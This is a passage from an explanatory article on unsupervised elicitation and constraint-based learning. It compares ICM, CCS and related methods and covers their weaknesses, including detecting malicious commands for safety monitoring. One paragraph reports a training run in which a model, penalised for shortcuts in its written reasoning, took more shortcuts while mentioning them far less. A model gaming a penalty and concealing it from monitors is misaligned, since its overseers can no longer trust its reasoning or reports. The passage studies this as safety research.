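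ICM is close to constraint-driven learning, which also picks a single labelling, but ICM scores each label in the context of all the others. In both methods, the constraint removes some labellings, and the model's own probabilities determine which of the rest is picked.

The results were much better than those of CCS. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
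| Correct maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Better of two responses (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The given labels are correct for the first two tasks. For Alpaca, each label is one person's judgment, while the test uses the majority judgment of four people, so ICM beat noisy human labels rather than correct ones. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

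Most of this success came from the language model. On TruthfulQA, removing the consistency constraint worsened the results only moderately. On Alpaca, the search without it almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The constraint was therefore essential for excluding this solution, but it didn't identify the good one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the pretrained model is a prior that favours some sets of answers over others. It describes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the search for coherent answers uses no labels.

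A prior of this kind can't supply a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions were only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance.

The problem is more worrying when the model strongly favours a wrong interpretation of the labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on such cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute and had reached similar accuracy in earlier work. It repeatedly labels examples with the model's previous answers. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.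 Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense.

On political statements, all the methods except combinations of many PCA probes followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even with prompts about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tried the cluster-based correction for CCS on some of the data and concluded that it made no meaningful difference to the results.

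### False and badly chosen constraints

A constraint can also exclude the right answer. If the designer wrongly requires exactly 4 of the 10 emails to be spam, all 210 labellings that fit are wrong. Requiring at least 2 spam emails is safer but rules out only 11 of the 1,024 labellings.

The effect of a false bound depends partly on how well the model already works. Suppose a classifier gives each of the three spam emails a 0.9 probability of being spam and each of the other seven 0.05. The expected number of spam emails is 3.05, so requiring at least 3 changes nothing. Requiring at least 5 multiplies each email's odds of being spam by 7.8, which raises the probability for each genuine email to 0.29. The divergence from the classifier's original predictions is 2.3 nats, large enough that a designer who saw it might question the bound. A classifier trained with the false bound from the start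 might never produce such a large divergence, because it could learn to mark five emails as spam.

Some methods rely on an unstated assumption about proportions. The penalty for using some digits more often than others is appropriate only if the digits are equally common. The assumption in CCS is less obvious. Before training the probe, CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the two words apart. But if every claim in the training data is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false.

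Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did perform significantly worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. When all of them were incorrect, it did as well as with balanced data or better, which this explanation does not predict. The imbalance was a bigger problem when the task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, which is closer to safety monitoring. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

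Requiring every claim to be confidently true or false can also be wrong. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions, which had no correct answer, as about the maths.

A constraint can have the right bound and still measure the wrong thing. In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and a longer safety report on the same model. The safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable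 run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

### When the data change

A constraint that was correct during training can later become false. Suppose 3 in 10 emails were spam during training and 6 in 10 are spam now. Given ten current emails, a classifier that assigns a spam probability of 0.95 to each of the six spam emails and 0.05 to each of the other four is working well. If the program still projects these predictions so that the expected number of spam emails is three, the probabilities for the six spam emails fall to about 0.5. The projection is the only source of error here, and the designer should update the constraint or drop it.

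A model may stop satisfying a constraint on new data even when the constraint is still true. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes that this might happen even if the semantic loss was exactly zero in training, particularly when the new data is of a different kind. Methods that apply the constraint to every prediction avoid invalid outputs, but they can't correct the concepts those outputs depend on.

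New data may also expose a shortcut that went unnoticed in training. The network that swaps 4 with 5 and 7 with 8 gets the right sum for 4 + 8 and for 5 + 7, but it reads 4 + 7 as 5 + 8 and answers 13. New images of the first two pairs would not reveal the mistake, so the test has to include a pair like 4 and 7, and someone has to know the correct sum. Canavan and colleagues warn that when people can't check a task, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice, a method's failure may stay hidden until it has catastrophic consequences.
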